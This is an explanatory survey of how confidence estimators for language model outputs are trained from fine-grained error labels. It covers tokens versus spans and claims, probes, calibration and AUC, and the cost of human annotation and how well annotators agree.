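# Training confidence estimators for language model outputs from fine-grained error annotations

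## What is being estimated, and the kinds of label that teach it

A confidence estimator is a classifier that scores how likely a language model's output, or a part of it, is to be correct. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a doctor or programmer who relies on a model needs some other sign of which parts to check. To build an estimator, researchers collect outputs, label the mistakes and fit a classifier to the labels. Fine-grained labels, which mark the word, line of code or reasoning step that is wrong, usually cost more to collect than a single verdict on a whole response. Much of the research in this area concerns what the extra detail adds.

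A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word is usually one token, while numbers, rare names and code often break into several. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) gives the example of SELECT, a keyword in the database language SQL, which one model splits into three tokens. To write a response, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A span is a run of consecutive tokens treated as one unit, such as a name or a date.

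Inside the model, each token passes through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a vector of numbers for the token, its hidden state at that layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a linear probe, the simplest kind:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

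Here h_i is the hidden state of token i at one chosen layer, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b but not the language model. Obeso and colleagues use hidden states from a layer about 95% of the way through the model's layers. Their p_i is the probability that token i belongs to an invented name, date or other entity, so it is an error score, and the matching confidence is 1 − p_i.

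*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network, arguing that linear probes catch only shallow patterns. An estimator can also be a language model itself. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to read a question with its answer and score every token of the answer.

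### One paragraph with one wrong date

Take this short answer to a question about a Scottish bridge:

> The Forth Bridge still carries trains across the Firth of Forth in eastern Scotland. The engineers John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. Construction began in 1882, and the bridge opened in 1896. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2015.

The bridge actually opened in 1890, but everything else in the paragraph is right. The table shows how a labeller could record the mistake. It assumes a tokeniser that treats each word and punctuation mark as one token and splits every year into two tokens, so 1896 becomes "18" and "96".

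| Label | Units in the paragraph | Units with the label "wrong" | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 1 | the whole paragraph | 100% |
| Span (names and dates) | 10 | "1896" | 10% |
| Token | 50 | "18" and "96" | 4% |

The base rate is the share of units in a dataset that are wrong, so it depends on the choice of unit. A hundred paragraphs like this one, with one mistake each, would have a base rate of 100% by response and 4% by token.

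Token labels often start as span labels. Obeso and colleagues give every token in a span the label of that span, and count tokens outside any span as free of error. This marks slightly too many tokens as wrong. In their example, "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is false. In the bridge paragraph, the true date also starts with "18", so strictly only "96" is wrong, one token in fifty. A labeller who marks the whole phrase "opened in 1896" labels four tokens as wrong.

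For each labeller, Min and colleagues mark a token as wrong if it overlaps any fragment the labeller flagged. They then average these marks over several labellers, which are language models, to get a soft label for the token. Suppose three of four labellers flag the date, and one of those three also includes "opened in". The tokens "18" and "96" then get a soft label of 0.75, and "opened" and "in" get 0.25.

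A response-level label for the same paragraph is "incorrect", which does not identify which of the fifty tokens is wrong. An estimator can still learn to score the parts from many such labels, an approach called multiple-instance learning. But long answers mix true and false claims, and Obeso and colleagues argue that a single judgment of the whole answer is then not enough for a user who needs to know which claims to distrust.

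The number an estimator should return also depends on the unit. If a response makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that the whole response is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### Why a token's probability is a different quantity

A language model already computes a probability for each token it writes, and that number is a tempting stand-in for confidence. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, set out the difference. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens, the model's probability for the response is a product:

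P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A confidence estimator c approximates another quantity:

c(x, y) ≈ P(y is correct | x, y)

Confidence is the probability that the content of a given output is correct. It differs from the product of the output's token probabilities, which is the probability that the model generates exactly that string.

A true statement can be an unlikely string because it can be worded in many ways. A model might give the correct opening year, 1890, in nine responses out of ten, but spread those responses evenly over six wordings ("opened in 1890", "the first trains crossed in 1890" and so on). Each wording then has a probability of 0.15, although the date is right 90% of the time. Semantic entropy, which Obeso and colleagues use for comparison, deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and measuring how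 widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. The repeated sampling takes a lot of compute.

A model can also assign high probability to a false statement. In image captioning, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, point out that a fluent, detailed caption with one wrong word may outrank a plainer caption with no errors. The problem is starker in mathematics, because once a derivation has reached the wrong total, the tokens that repeat that total have a probability close to 1. Ma and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on GSMHard, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model answered 35% of them correctly, yet the average gap between the probability of its answer tokens and its accuracy was 62 percentage points.

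Combining probabilities over the whole response helps somewhat. On GSMHard, the gap fell to 46 points when Ma and colleagues averaged over all tokens, including the working, and to 32 points when they used the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to a single improbable token. An ordinary average can stay high despite such a token. If 49 tokens of the bridge paragraph have probability 0.99 and "96" has 0.2, the mean is still 0.97.

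On GSM8K, an easier set where the same model was right 82% of the time, the plain average of token probability over all tokens came within about 5 points of the model's accuracy. This close match is probably partly luck, because the figures imply an average of roughly 0.8 on both sets. Token probabilities do carry information about errors: Ma and colleagues found that the running averages for right and wrong solutions diverged as the text went on. But the probabilities are more useful as evidence for an estimator than as the estimate itself.

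### Measuring an estimator

Suppose an estimator scores 1,000 spans, of which 100 are wrong, a base rate of 10%. It flags 120 spans as errors, and 60 of them are. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 60 out of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of errors that the estimator catches, 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* that the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a high F1 requires both to be high.

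Accuracy is a poor measure of an estimator when errors are rare. The estimator above classifies 900 of the 1,000 spans correctly, but an estimator that never flagged anything would also get 900 right.

Precision also depends on the base rate of errors, so a precision figure means little without that rate. If only 20 spans in 1,000 are wrong, an estimator with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms (60 in 900 correct spans) catches 12 errors and raises about 65 false alarms. Its precision drops from 50% to about 16%.

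Token-level F1 is also unsuitable for responses without errors, because recall is undefined for them. Min and colleagues therefore report F1 on responses that contain errors and, for error-free responses, the share of tokens left unflagged. On Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, their smallest detector reached an F1 of 64% and left 95% of the tokens in error-free solutions unflagged. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model some fifty times larger, scored 55% and nearly 100%. The small detector was better at finding errors but raised more false alarms. The reference labels came from two stronger language models, GPT-5 and o3, so the scores measure agreement with those models.

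Precision, recall and F1 all depend on a threshold, the score above which the estimator flags a unit. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require choosing one. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong unit gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. If two wrong spans score 0.8 and 0.3, and three correct spans score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong span scores higher in five of the six wrong-correct pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

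AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every error score leaves it unchanged but spoils calibration. When an estimator is calibrated, about 90% of the spans to which it gives a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme show why this matters with a system that translates spoken or written instructions into programs for a robot. The system should wait or ask for clarification when its confidence is low, but it becomes unusable if it asks too often. A designer can choose a sensible cut-off only if the confidence scores are calibrated.

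Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. An estimator that gives every span a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where 90% of spans are correct, but its AUC is 0.5. The usual measure of miscalibration is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which Ma and colleagues measured. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between each probability and its outcome, reflects both calibration and ranking.

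### From speech recognition to language models

Word-level confidence estimation began in speech recognition, where errors were frequent and labels were easy to make. Given a correct transcript, a program can line it up with the recogniser's output and mark each word as right or wrong. Gillick, Ito and Young (1997), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, defined confidence as the probability that a recognised word is correct, and fitted logistic regression (the same formula as a linear probe) to five measurements for each word. The most informative was usually the share of the recogniser's 100 best alternative transcripts that had the same word in the same place. Their baseline gave every word the same confidence, equal to the long-run share of correct words. On telephone conversations, the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual outcome rose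 modestly, from 0.53 with the baseline to 0.59 with the regression.

*Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues, 1997) replaced the regression with a neural network that used thirteen measurements. A word counted as correct only if it matched a transcript word and overlapped it in time by more than half. Trained on about 20,500 labelled words, the network had a 28% error rate on test data in telling right words from wrong ones, compared with 49% using the base rate alone. As an early check of calibration, the paper also plotted the network's estimates against observed frequencies and found them close to the diagonal.

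Learned scorers still tend to beat simple uncertainty measures in speech, though the margin varies. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) compared several methods on distant-microphone recordings where 16% to 25% of tokens were wrong. It used average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds and equals the base rate for a random scorer. On business meetings, the paper's learned scorer reached 56.5%, against 38.7% for entropy, a measure of how spread out the recogniser's predictions are. On one set of dinner-party recordings, the figures were 44.1% and 41.3%, and several other methods scored lower than entropy.

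Gandrabur and Foster (2003) brought the idea to machine translation in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, using a tool that suggests the next few words to a translator as they type. They trained a second, smaller model to predict whether a suggestion was correct, from the translation model's own "native" probability and other features. For the translation model with the worst native probabilities, this raised the area under their version of the curve from 0.80 to 0.87. For two models with better native probabilities, the area rose only from about 0.86 to just over 0.86. How much a separate estimator helps therefore depends on how poor the original probabilities are.

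Correctness was harder to label in translation because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Gandrabur and Foster counted a suggestion as correct only if it matched the reference translation word for word. This suited their tool, which had to guess what one translator intended, but it would reject many good translations in other settings. In *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) studied both words and whole sentences in Chinese-to-English output, and proposed several definitions of correctness because there was no obvious one.

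Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, estimated a word's confidence by adding up the probabilities of the candidate translations that contain it. Because the same word can appear in different positions, they tried several rules for what counts as containing it. They also cite Quirk (2004), who found that a small set of manual labels trained better estimators for scoring sentences than a large set of automatic ones. The field later became known as quality estimation, and its shared tasks asked teams to mark the wrong words in finished translations.

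With large language models, researchers turned their attention to invented facts. Luo and colleagues describe HaDes, a 2022 dataset built from Wikipedia passages in which a language model had replaced some words. Human judges decided whether particular spans were false. Of the 10,954 examples on which the judges agreed, 54.5% were false. That is far above the share of wrong tokens in ordinary output, so a detector would be less precise in use than on HaDes.

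Obeso and colleagues labelled long model-written answers by having another language model check each name, date and citation with web search. On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, against 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable adapters to Llama's layers raised the AUC to 0.90.

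## Choosing what to mark as an error

Anyone who labels a model's output must first decide what unit to label. The choice is easy in the bridge paragraph, because only one date is wrong. Other errors lie in the relation between two correct names or in something the model left out. For these errors, some units work much better than others.

| Unit | Catches | Misses | Maps to exact tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
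| Token | Any wrong word, number or symbol | Omissions | Yes |
| Named entity | Invented or misused names, dates, quantities and citations | Wrong verbs, negations and causal links | Yes |
| Factual claim | False relations between real things | Faulty code or algebra, and omissions | Not directly, because a claim rewords the text |
| Line of code | Any faulty statement | Which part of the line is wrong | Only to the whole line |
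| Reasoning step | Miscalculations and invalid inferences | Which part of the step is wrong | Only where steps have clear boundaries |
| Smallest correcting edit | Anything a correction changes, including gaps | Errors with no agreed correction | Yes, with a special rule for insertions |

In mathematical solutions, Min and colleagues mark errors by token rather than by step. A process reward model scores each step, so it needs the solution to be divided into steps first. They argue that this is difficult when a model writes free-form text without clear breaks, and that a step is too coarse to show exactly where the mistake is.

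*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) defines the error in a program as whatever the smallest successful repair changes. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o wrote a function that rotates the digits of a number. The function was supposed to reverse the digits if the shift is greater than the number of digits, but it tested for "greater than or equal to". Only one token is wrong, but a line-level label would mark the whole line.

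To find such repairs, they gave each program that failed its tests to two stronger models. They kept only the repairs that passed every test, and chose the one that changed or added the fewest lines. If neither model succeeded, they compared the program with a reference solution when the dataset had one. For GPT-4o's programs, the models' repairs changed 39% of the tokens on average, and the reference solutions changed 65%. Part of this gap reflects harder problems, because reference solutions were used only for programs that the models could not repair. But a reference solution can also differ from a nearly correct program in ways unrelated to the bug, such as naming and structure.

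Even the smallest repair can change much of a program. It altered 16% of the tokens on HumanEval+, a set of short functions, and 46% on the much harder LiveCodeBench. When nearly half the program has to change, the labels show what was rewritten more than where the error is.

### Entities against claims

For factual text, the main choice is between marking entities and marking claims. A claim here is a short sentence that states one piece of information. Fact-checking systems such as FActScore and SAFE split a response into claims and check each one against outside sources.

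Obeso and colleagues argue for marking entities instead of claims. Splitting text into claims rewords it, so the claims no longer map onto the original tokens, and a token-level estimator needs that mapping for training. A claim also can't be scored until its sentence is complete, whereas a probe can score a name or date as the model writes it. Claims take more work to check too, because one sentence can yield tens of them, each needing several searches. They also argue that marking entities misses few errors, because a false claim typically contains an invented or misused entity.

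The first two points matter less if the estimator only has to score finished text. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) found that a small probe on hidden states performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. But as Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) note in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, such a probe gives one score per claim, which does not identify which tokens are wrong.

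The last point, that false claims contain bad entities, is the most open to doubt. In the sentence "John Fowler designed the Tay Bridge", Fowler and the bridge are both real, but he did not design it. A labeller who checked only whether each entity exists would find nothing wrong. Obeso and colleagues anticipate this in their instructions to the labelling model, which require an entity to be "correct in the context of the sentence and the instruction". By that standard the sentence contains an error, and which entity is wrong can depend on the user's question. The error is "John Fowler" if the user asked who designed the Tay Bridge, and "Tay Bridge" if the user asked what Fowler designed.

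The labelling model seems to apply this broader standard. One medical answer recommended lithium, valproate or carbamazepine as first-line treatment for mania after childbirth. All three are real drugs, but the labelling model flagged valproate as contraindicated for this use.

Entity labels fail when the false word is not an entity. Suppose the bridge paragraph began "The Forth Bridge no longer carries trains across the Firth of Forth in eastern Scotland". Every name is correct, but the words "no longer" are false, so a labeller restricted to entities has nothing suitable to mark. A labeller working with claims would judge the statement false.

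Errors outside named entities are probably common. In *Hallu Entity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Words outside named entities made up 73.8% of the text, and 18.2% of them were wrong. Named entities had nearly twice that error rate, so roughly 60% of the wrong words lay outside them. That share overstates what labelling only entities would miss, because a false statement often contains both a wrong date and wrong ordinary words, and marking the date is enough to warn the reader. Still, it is too high to treat text outside named entities as safe.

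As a compromise between the two units, Yeh and colleagues divided the whole text into short meaningful units, averaging 1.63 words. These include phrases that aren't names, such as "strategic thinking". They labeled the units using existing verdicts on claims. For example, one biography described Lanny Flaherty as "an American actor born on December 18, 1949". The claim that he is American is true and the claim about his birth date is false, so "American" is labeled "correct" and "December 18, 1949" is labeled "wrong". GPT-4o matched the verdicts to the units, and people checked its work.

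The method works well when each claim adds one new detail about a known subject, as in a biography. It offers no obvious way to label the claim about Fowler and the Tay Bridge, which is false but where either name could be the error. Obeso and colleagues list ambiguous mapping between claims and entities as one limitation of their labels, and leave relation errors to future work.

Entities are therefore a reasonable choice for answers with many names, dates and citations, especially if the estimator must flag errors while the model is still generating text. The wider units of Yeh and colleagues are safer for explanations, arguments and advice, where much of the content is in verbs and qualifiers.

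### From marked characters to token labels

Labellers mark stretches of characters, but an estimator scores tokens. The overlap rule of Min and colleagues connects the two, and a single shared character is enough. If a token runs from character s up to but not including character e, and the span runs from u up to but not including v, the rule is:

label = 1 if s < v and u < e, otherwise 0

In the sentence "Construction began in 1882, and the bridge opened in 1896.", the wrong date runs from character 53 to 57, counting from zero. The token "18" runs from 53 to 55 and "96" from 55 to 57, so both overlap the span and get the label 1. The full stop runs from 57 to 58. It touches the span but shares no character with it, so it gets 0. If a labeller included the full stop in the span, it would get the label 1 too.

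The true date is 1890, so strictly only the final "6" is wrong. Marking that one character still makes the whole token "96" wrong, because a token cannot be partly wrong. If the tokeniser kept "1896" as one token, the same mark would make the entire year wrong. It is therefore better to store the labels as character positions and convert them to token labels last, so that the same labels can be used for models with different tokenisers.

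*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) uses a stricter rule for whole words, counting a word as wrong only if the span covers more than half its characters. This protects against a mark that runs a letter or two into the next word, but it can also discard a precise mark. If a labeller marks only the "96" in "1896", the span covers exactly half the word, so the year counts as correct.

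Neither rule can fix a span that was too long when it was marked. Obeso and colleagues ask their labelling model for the shortest possible span ("Sarah Chen" rather than "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT"), but the error may be only part of an entity. The labelling model judged one journal citation correct except for the issue number. Marking the whole citation as wrong would teach an estimator that the authors, title and year are wrong too. Some training losses allow for this by requiring only one token in the span to score high.

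Spans are often longer still when labellers mark phrases instead of entities. RAGTruth is a collection of model answers based on supplied documents. People marked passages in the answers that contradict the documents or are not supported by them. Itkin counted 13,277 marked spans, with a median length of five words and a mean of 9.4. Only 10.5% were a single word, and 9.2% were longer than twenty words.

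### Errors that no single span fits

When a model omits code, there is no token to mark as an error. If a program needs `range(1, n)` and the model writes `range(n)`, every token it wrote also appears in the corrected program, so a labeller who marked only changed tokens would find no error. To catch omissions in code edits, Gros and Devanbu count a token as correct only if the repair leaves it unchanged and inserts nothing immediately before it. The `n` in `range(n)` is then marked as an error, although it stays in the program.

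A line counts as correct only if all its tokens are correct, so a single token marked as an error makes the whole line wrong. If an entire line is missing, the label falls on the start of the next line, which may itself be correct, though a reviewer would still be looking in the right place. Text missing from the end of a program has no token after it, so the rule leaves that gap unmarked unless the labels also cover an end-of-text token.

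Translation could use the same device, because the source sentence shows what is missing and roughly where it belongs. The device suits open-ended answers less well. If an answer names only two of the three road and rail bridges at Queensferry and is otherwise correct, there is no particular place where the third should have appeared. A label on the whole response, such as "incomplete", is more accurate than a mark at an arbitrary point.

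Other errors have several equally good corrections. "John Fowler designed the Tay Bridge" becomes true if an editor changes either the engineer or the bridge. The two corrections are about the same size, so choosing the smallest one does not decide between them. Ties are also possible in code. Gros and Devanbu measure a repair in lines, so changing one symbol counts the same as rewriting the whole line.

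If the user's question doesn't settle which span to mark, soft labels can record the labellers' disagreement. If half of them mark "John Fowler" and half mark "Tay Bridge", each span gets a label of 0.5. But treating these labels as independent probabilities would give a 75% chance that the sentence contains an error, when it certainly does. A second label on the whole sentence would record that it contains an error.

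A third difficulty is text that follows validly from an earlier mistake. Suppose the bridge paragraph went on to say that construction took fourteen years. That is the correct difference between 1882 and 1896, but construction took eight years. A labeller could mark both "1896" and "fourteen", because both are false, or only "1896", because the subtraction is sound.

The smallest-edit rule gives different results in prose and in code. If a paragraph states a wrong opening year and a duration based on it, an editor has to change both numbers. In a program that stores the year once and calculates the duration from it, changing the year also corrects the duration, so the line that calculates it counts as correct.

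Marking both numbers is the better default for a confidence estimator, since the score should reflect whether the content is true. Marking only the first mistake is more useful for finding where the reasoning went wrong. A labeller can serve both purposes by marking "fourteen" as wrong and recording that the error comes from "1896". Inherited errors, like the repeated wrong totals in arithmetic, are also likely to have high token probabilities, which makes them harder to detect.

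### Why the first token of a false span stands out

All these conversion rules give every token in a marked span the same label. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested whether those tokens are equally easy to detect. They used RAGTruth answers from four open models (three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral), with 1,395 to 1,953 false spans per model. For each token, they recomputed the model's output probabilities and derived uncertainty signals such as entropy.

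They then grouped the false tokens by position in the span (first, second and so on) and compared each group with the correct tokens. For the first token, entropy and perplexity (how improbable the chosen token was) gave an AUC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every signal was only slightly better than chance, with an AUC just over 0.5. The first-token result varied widely between individual responses.

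A likely explanation is that the model has several plausible options at the start of an invented name or phrase, and far fewer afterwards. Once it has written the first name of a nonexistent person, a plausible surname is easy to predict. The pattern may not hold for every span. In "1896", the first token also begins the true date, so the choice that makes the date wrong comes at "96".

Part of the effect may arise because false spans often begin with a name or number, where models tend to be uncertain even when they are right. Yeh and colleagues found that some uncertainty scores are often high for named entities in general. Snel and Oh checked tokens at matching positions in error-free responses, but a closer control would compare the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of true ones.

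Hidden states give a better chance of detecting the later tokens of a false span. Gupta and Buscaldi trained a small neural network on hidden states from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to classify each token as correct, the first token of a false span, or a later token of a false span. The AUC was 0.900 for first tokens and 0.716 for later ones. These figures are not directly comparable with Snel and Oh's, because each AUC measures how well the network separated one class from all other tokens, including the other kind of false token. They also come from a single training run.

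The choice of measure matters here too. At a fixed threshold, the same network had an F1 of 0.35 on first tokens and 0.49 on later ones. First tokens made up 2.4% of the test text and later ones 26.6%, so even a low rate of false alarms produced many of them relative to the number of first tokens.

Labelling every token in an error span alike can therefore make a signal that is good at finding where errors begin look almost useless. With a mean span of 9.4 words, only about 11% of the wrong words in RAGTruth come first in their span. If a signal has an AUC of 0.8 on those and 0.52 on the rest, its AUC over all wrong words is 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.52, or about 0.55. Itkin measured an AUC of 0.551 for entropy on RAGTruth and attributes the low figure to computing entropy with a small outside model, but the arithmetic suggests that position in the span could explain much of it.

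Long spans count for more than short ones. A fabricated twenty-token phrase contributes ten times as many labels as a wrong year of two tokens, although the wrong year may do more harm.

Labelling the later tokens of an error span as correct would be a mistake, because they are still false and a reader needs the whole span marked. An estimator that reads neighbouring words together can also use evidence from the start of the span to score later words. In Itkin's data, the word after a wrong word was also wrong 90% of the time, and such an estimator's average error score rose from 0.50 just before a span to 0.62 fifteen words into it.

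A better solution is to keep the full span and record where it begins, as Gupta and Buscaldi do. The same labels can then train an estimator to find the start of an error, score every token or give one score per span. Finding the start is the hardest of these to learn from a small dataset because so few tokens begin an error. In the Mistral answers that Gupta and Buscaldi took from RAGTruth, only 57 of 11,914 test tokens began a false span.

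## Labels from human annotators

An annotator has to decide whether something is wrong, and then which characters to highlight. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from machine translation, where researchers use marked errors to compare systems. Two common schemes are Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and the lighter Error Span Annotation (ESA). RAGTruth's annotators followed a similar procedure for answers based on supplied documents.

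### How people mark errors

MQM is a catalogue of translation errors that each project adapts to its needs. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for general use and hired professional translators to mark the output of leading systems. Three translators from a pool of six marked each segment, which is one or more sentences long. A translator reads the document in order, with the source text alongside, and follows these steps:

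1. Highlight each error as narrowly as possible, so that two mistranslated words get two marks. If the translation leaves something out, highlight the missing content in the source.
2. Choose a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or punctuation.
3. Choose a severity: major if the error could mislead a reader, minor if it is noticeable but harmless, neutral if it is a matter of taste.
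4. Mark at most five errors per segment, keeping the most severe. If the text is too garbled to separate the errors, mark the whole segment as a "non-translation".

Freitag and colleagues convert the marks to a score, counting 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. A confidence estimator instead needs a yes-or-no label for each token, so someone has to decide which marks count as errors. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) counts every marked token as wrong, whether the error is major or minor. With Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German marks, that choice would include many trivial errors, because only 12% of the marks were major and 20% concerned punctuation.

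The limit of five marked errors per segment also produces wrong labels. Any error after the fifth has no mark, so a program that turns marks into labels will record it as correct. It is safer to leave segments with five marks out of the training data.

ESA drops the categories. In the version introduced in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators highlight each error, label it minor or major, and use a special tag for missing content. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. Translators and bilingual speakers can do this without MQM training. Professional translators used ESA at WMT 2024, part of an annual translation competition. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that the resulting dataset contains nearly 50,000 outputs.

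In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six language models the same 2,965 tasks, which produced 17,790 responses. Each task was to answer a question from three passages, describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, or summarise a news story. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six responses on one page, and labelled each error they marked as a conflict with the source or an unsupported addition, and as evident or subtle. Two annotators marked each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably.

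RAGTruth's annotations record whether a response is faithful to its source, not whether it is true. If a model adds a fact that the source does not mention, the annotators mark it as an error and flag it as possibly true. In question answering, 29% of the marked spans carry this flag. An estimator meant to predict truth should not be trained with those spans labeled as false.

### What marking costs

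Kocmi and colleagues had separate groups of annotators mark the same English-to-German translations under MQM and ESA. The median time per paragraph was 38 seconds for MQM and 29 seconds for ESA. Averaging each annotator's median instead gave 49 and 34 seconds. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators, so MQM cost about 2.6 to 2.9 times as much in wages per paragraph. Freitag and colleagues cite an estimate of about $1 per segment for three MQM annotators, and note that the cost varies widely.

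These comparisons are between two ways of marking errors. Kocmi and colleagues had no timings for annotators who gave only a score, but they estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as giving it a single score.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) came closer to a direct comparison in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They paid crowd workers to mark errors in short answers based on supplied passages, and paid the same group to compare whole answers without marking errors. Marking one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, as did comparing four answers in all six possible pairs. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer.

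That ratio overstates the cost of the marks themselves, because the workers who marked an answer also identified missing information and wrote a corrected version. The workers who compared answers also had less reading to do per answer, since they read the passages once for all four. A project that collects marks can reduce the reading in the same way, as Niu and colleagues did by showing six responses to each source on one page.

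Even a simple verdict on a response can be slow to collect. For *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), external annotators checked 274 answers for invented content and missing arguments. Five people judged each answer, and the work took 25 hours at $49 an hour. That comes to about 66 seconds and 90 cents per verdict, or five and a half minutes of annotator time per answer.

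Five and a half minutes is close to the six that a worker in Wu and colleagues' study spent marking and correcting an answer. The comparison is rough because the texts and instructions differed, but it suggests that much of the time goes to reading and checking, which a careful verdict also requires. A project with a fixed budget may have to choose between detailed marks from one person and verdicts from several.

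### Disagreement about errors and about their boundaries

If one annotator marks "1896" as an error in the bridge paragraph, a second may highlight more text for the same error or miss it. Most agreement measures combine these two kinds of disagreement into one number.

Character overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of characters that both annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. If one annotator marks "1896" (4 characters) and the other marks "opened in 1896" (14 characters), the overlap is 4/14, or 0.29.

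Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators placed their marks at random. The two annotators give the same label to 48 of the 50 tokens, so p_o is 0.96. One marked 4% of the tokens and the other 8%, so p_e is 0.04 × 0.08 + 0.96 × 0.92, or 0.886. Kappa is therefore 0.65.

| Second annotator marks | Found the wrong date? | Character overlap with "1896" | Kappa over 50 tokens |
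|---|---|---|---|
| "1896" | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "opened in 1896" | Yes | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| The whole sentence | Yes | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Nothing | No | 0 | 0 |
| "2015" | No | 0 | −0.04 |

An annotator who marks the whole sentence containing an error has found the error, but scores little better than one who marks nothing. It is more informative to report both how many of one annotator's marks touch a mark by the other and how closely the matching marks overlap. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses Krippendorff's unitised alpha, a reliability measure for tasks where annotators choose the boundaries of their own marks.

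Both kinds of disagreement are common. Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, asked three to five professional translators per language pair to mark the same 150 sentences with MQM categories. Kappa averaged only 0.30. In one Spanish sentence, two translators identified the same two errors but had a kappa of 0.53 because they drew the boundaries differently. They disagreed, for example, on whether to mark "sido" or the whole verb, "había sido". Only one of three translators noticed a third error in the sentence.

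Some RAGTruth marks are much longer than the error. Niu and colleagues cite an answer that recommends an ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", where the source says 24 to 30 weeks. The annotator marked all eleven words, although changing the two numbers would correct the statement. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues faced the same problem in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2024), when they trained translation models on about 59,000 MQM-marked translations. They penalized each marked span as a whole, so that training could determine which of its tokens to make less likely.

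Starting a mark too early is especially harmful because, as Snel and Oh found, the first false token is the easiest to detect. If an annotator starts the mark at "opened", the label for the start of the error falls on a correct word.

Two workers rarely chose exactly the same boundaries for an error, so Wu and colleagues trained their models on whole sentences and sub-sentences (the stretches between commas or semicolons), where workers agreed more often. This gave up some precision about where the error was. Workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92% of cases. For irrelevant or repetitive text, they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences. Boundaries matter less when the text already comes in units, such as the solution steps that people labelled for the mathematics dataset PRM800K.

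Larger units do not help if annotators disagree about what counts as an error. In a study by Lommel and colleagues, the most lenient Spanish-to-English translator marked 98 errors and the strictest marked 255 in the same sentences. Kocmi and colleagues found a wider gap between two groups using MQM on the same translations, with one group marking 0.53 errors per segment and the other 3.37. They attribute most of this gap to differences between the groups.

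Lenient annotators seem to mark mainly a subset of what strict ones mark. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, 93% of ESA marks touched a mark by the stricter MQM group, but ESA marks covered only 29% of MQM marks. The 93% is probably too high, because the calculation counts a segment without ESA marks as fully covered. Even so, the asymmetry suggests that much of the disagreement is about how serious a flaw must be before it is marked.

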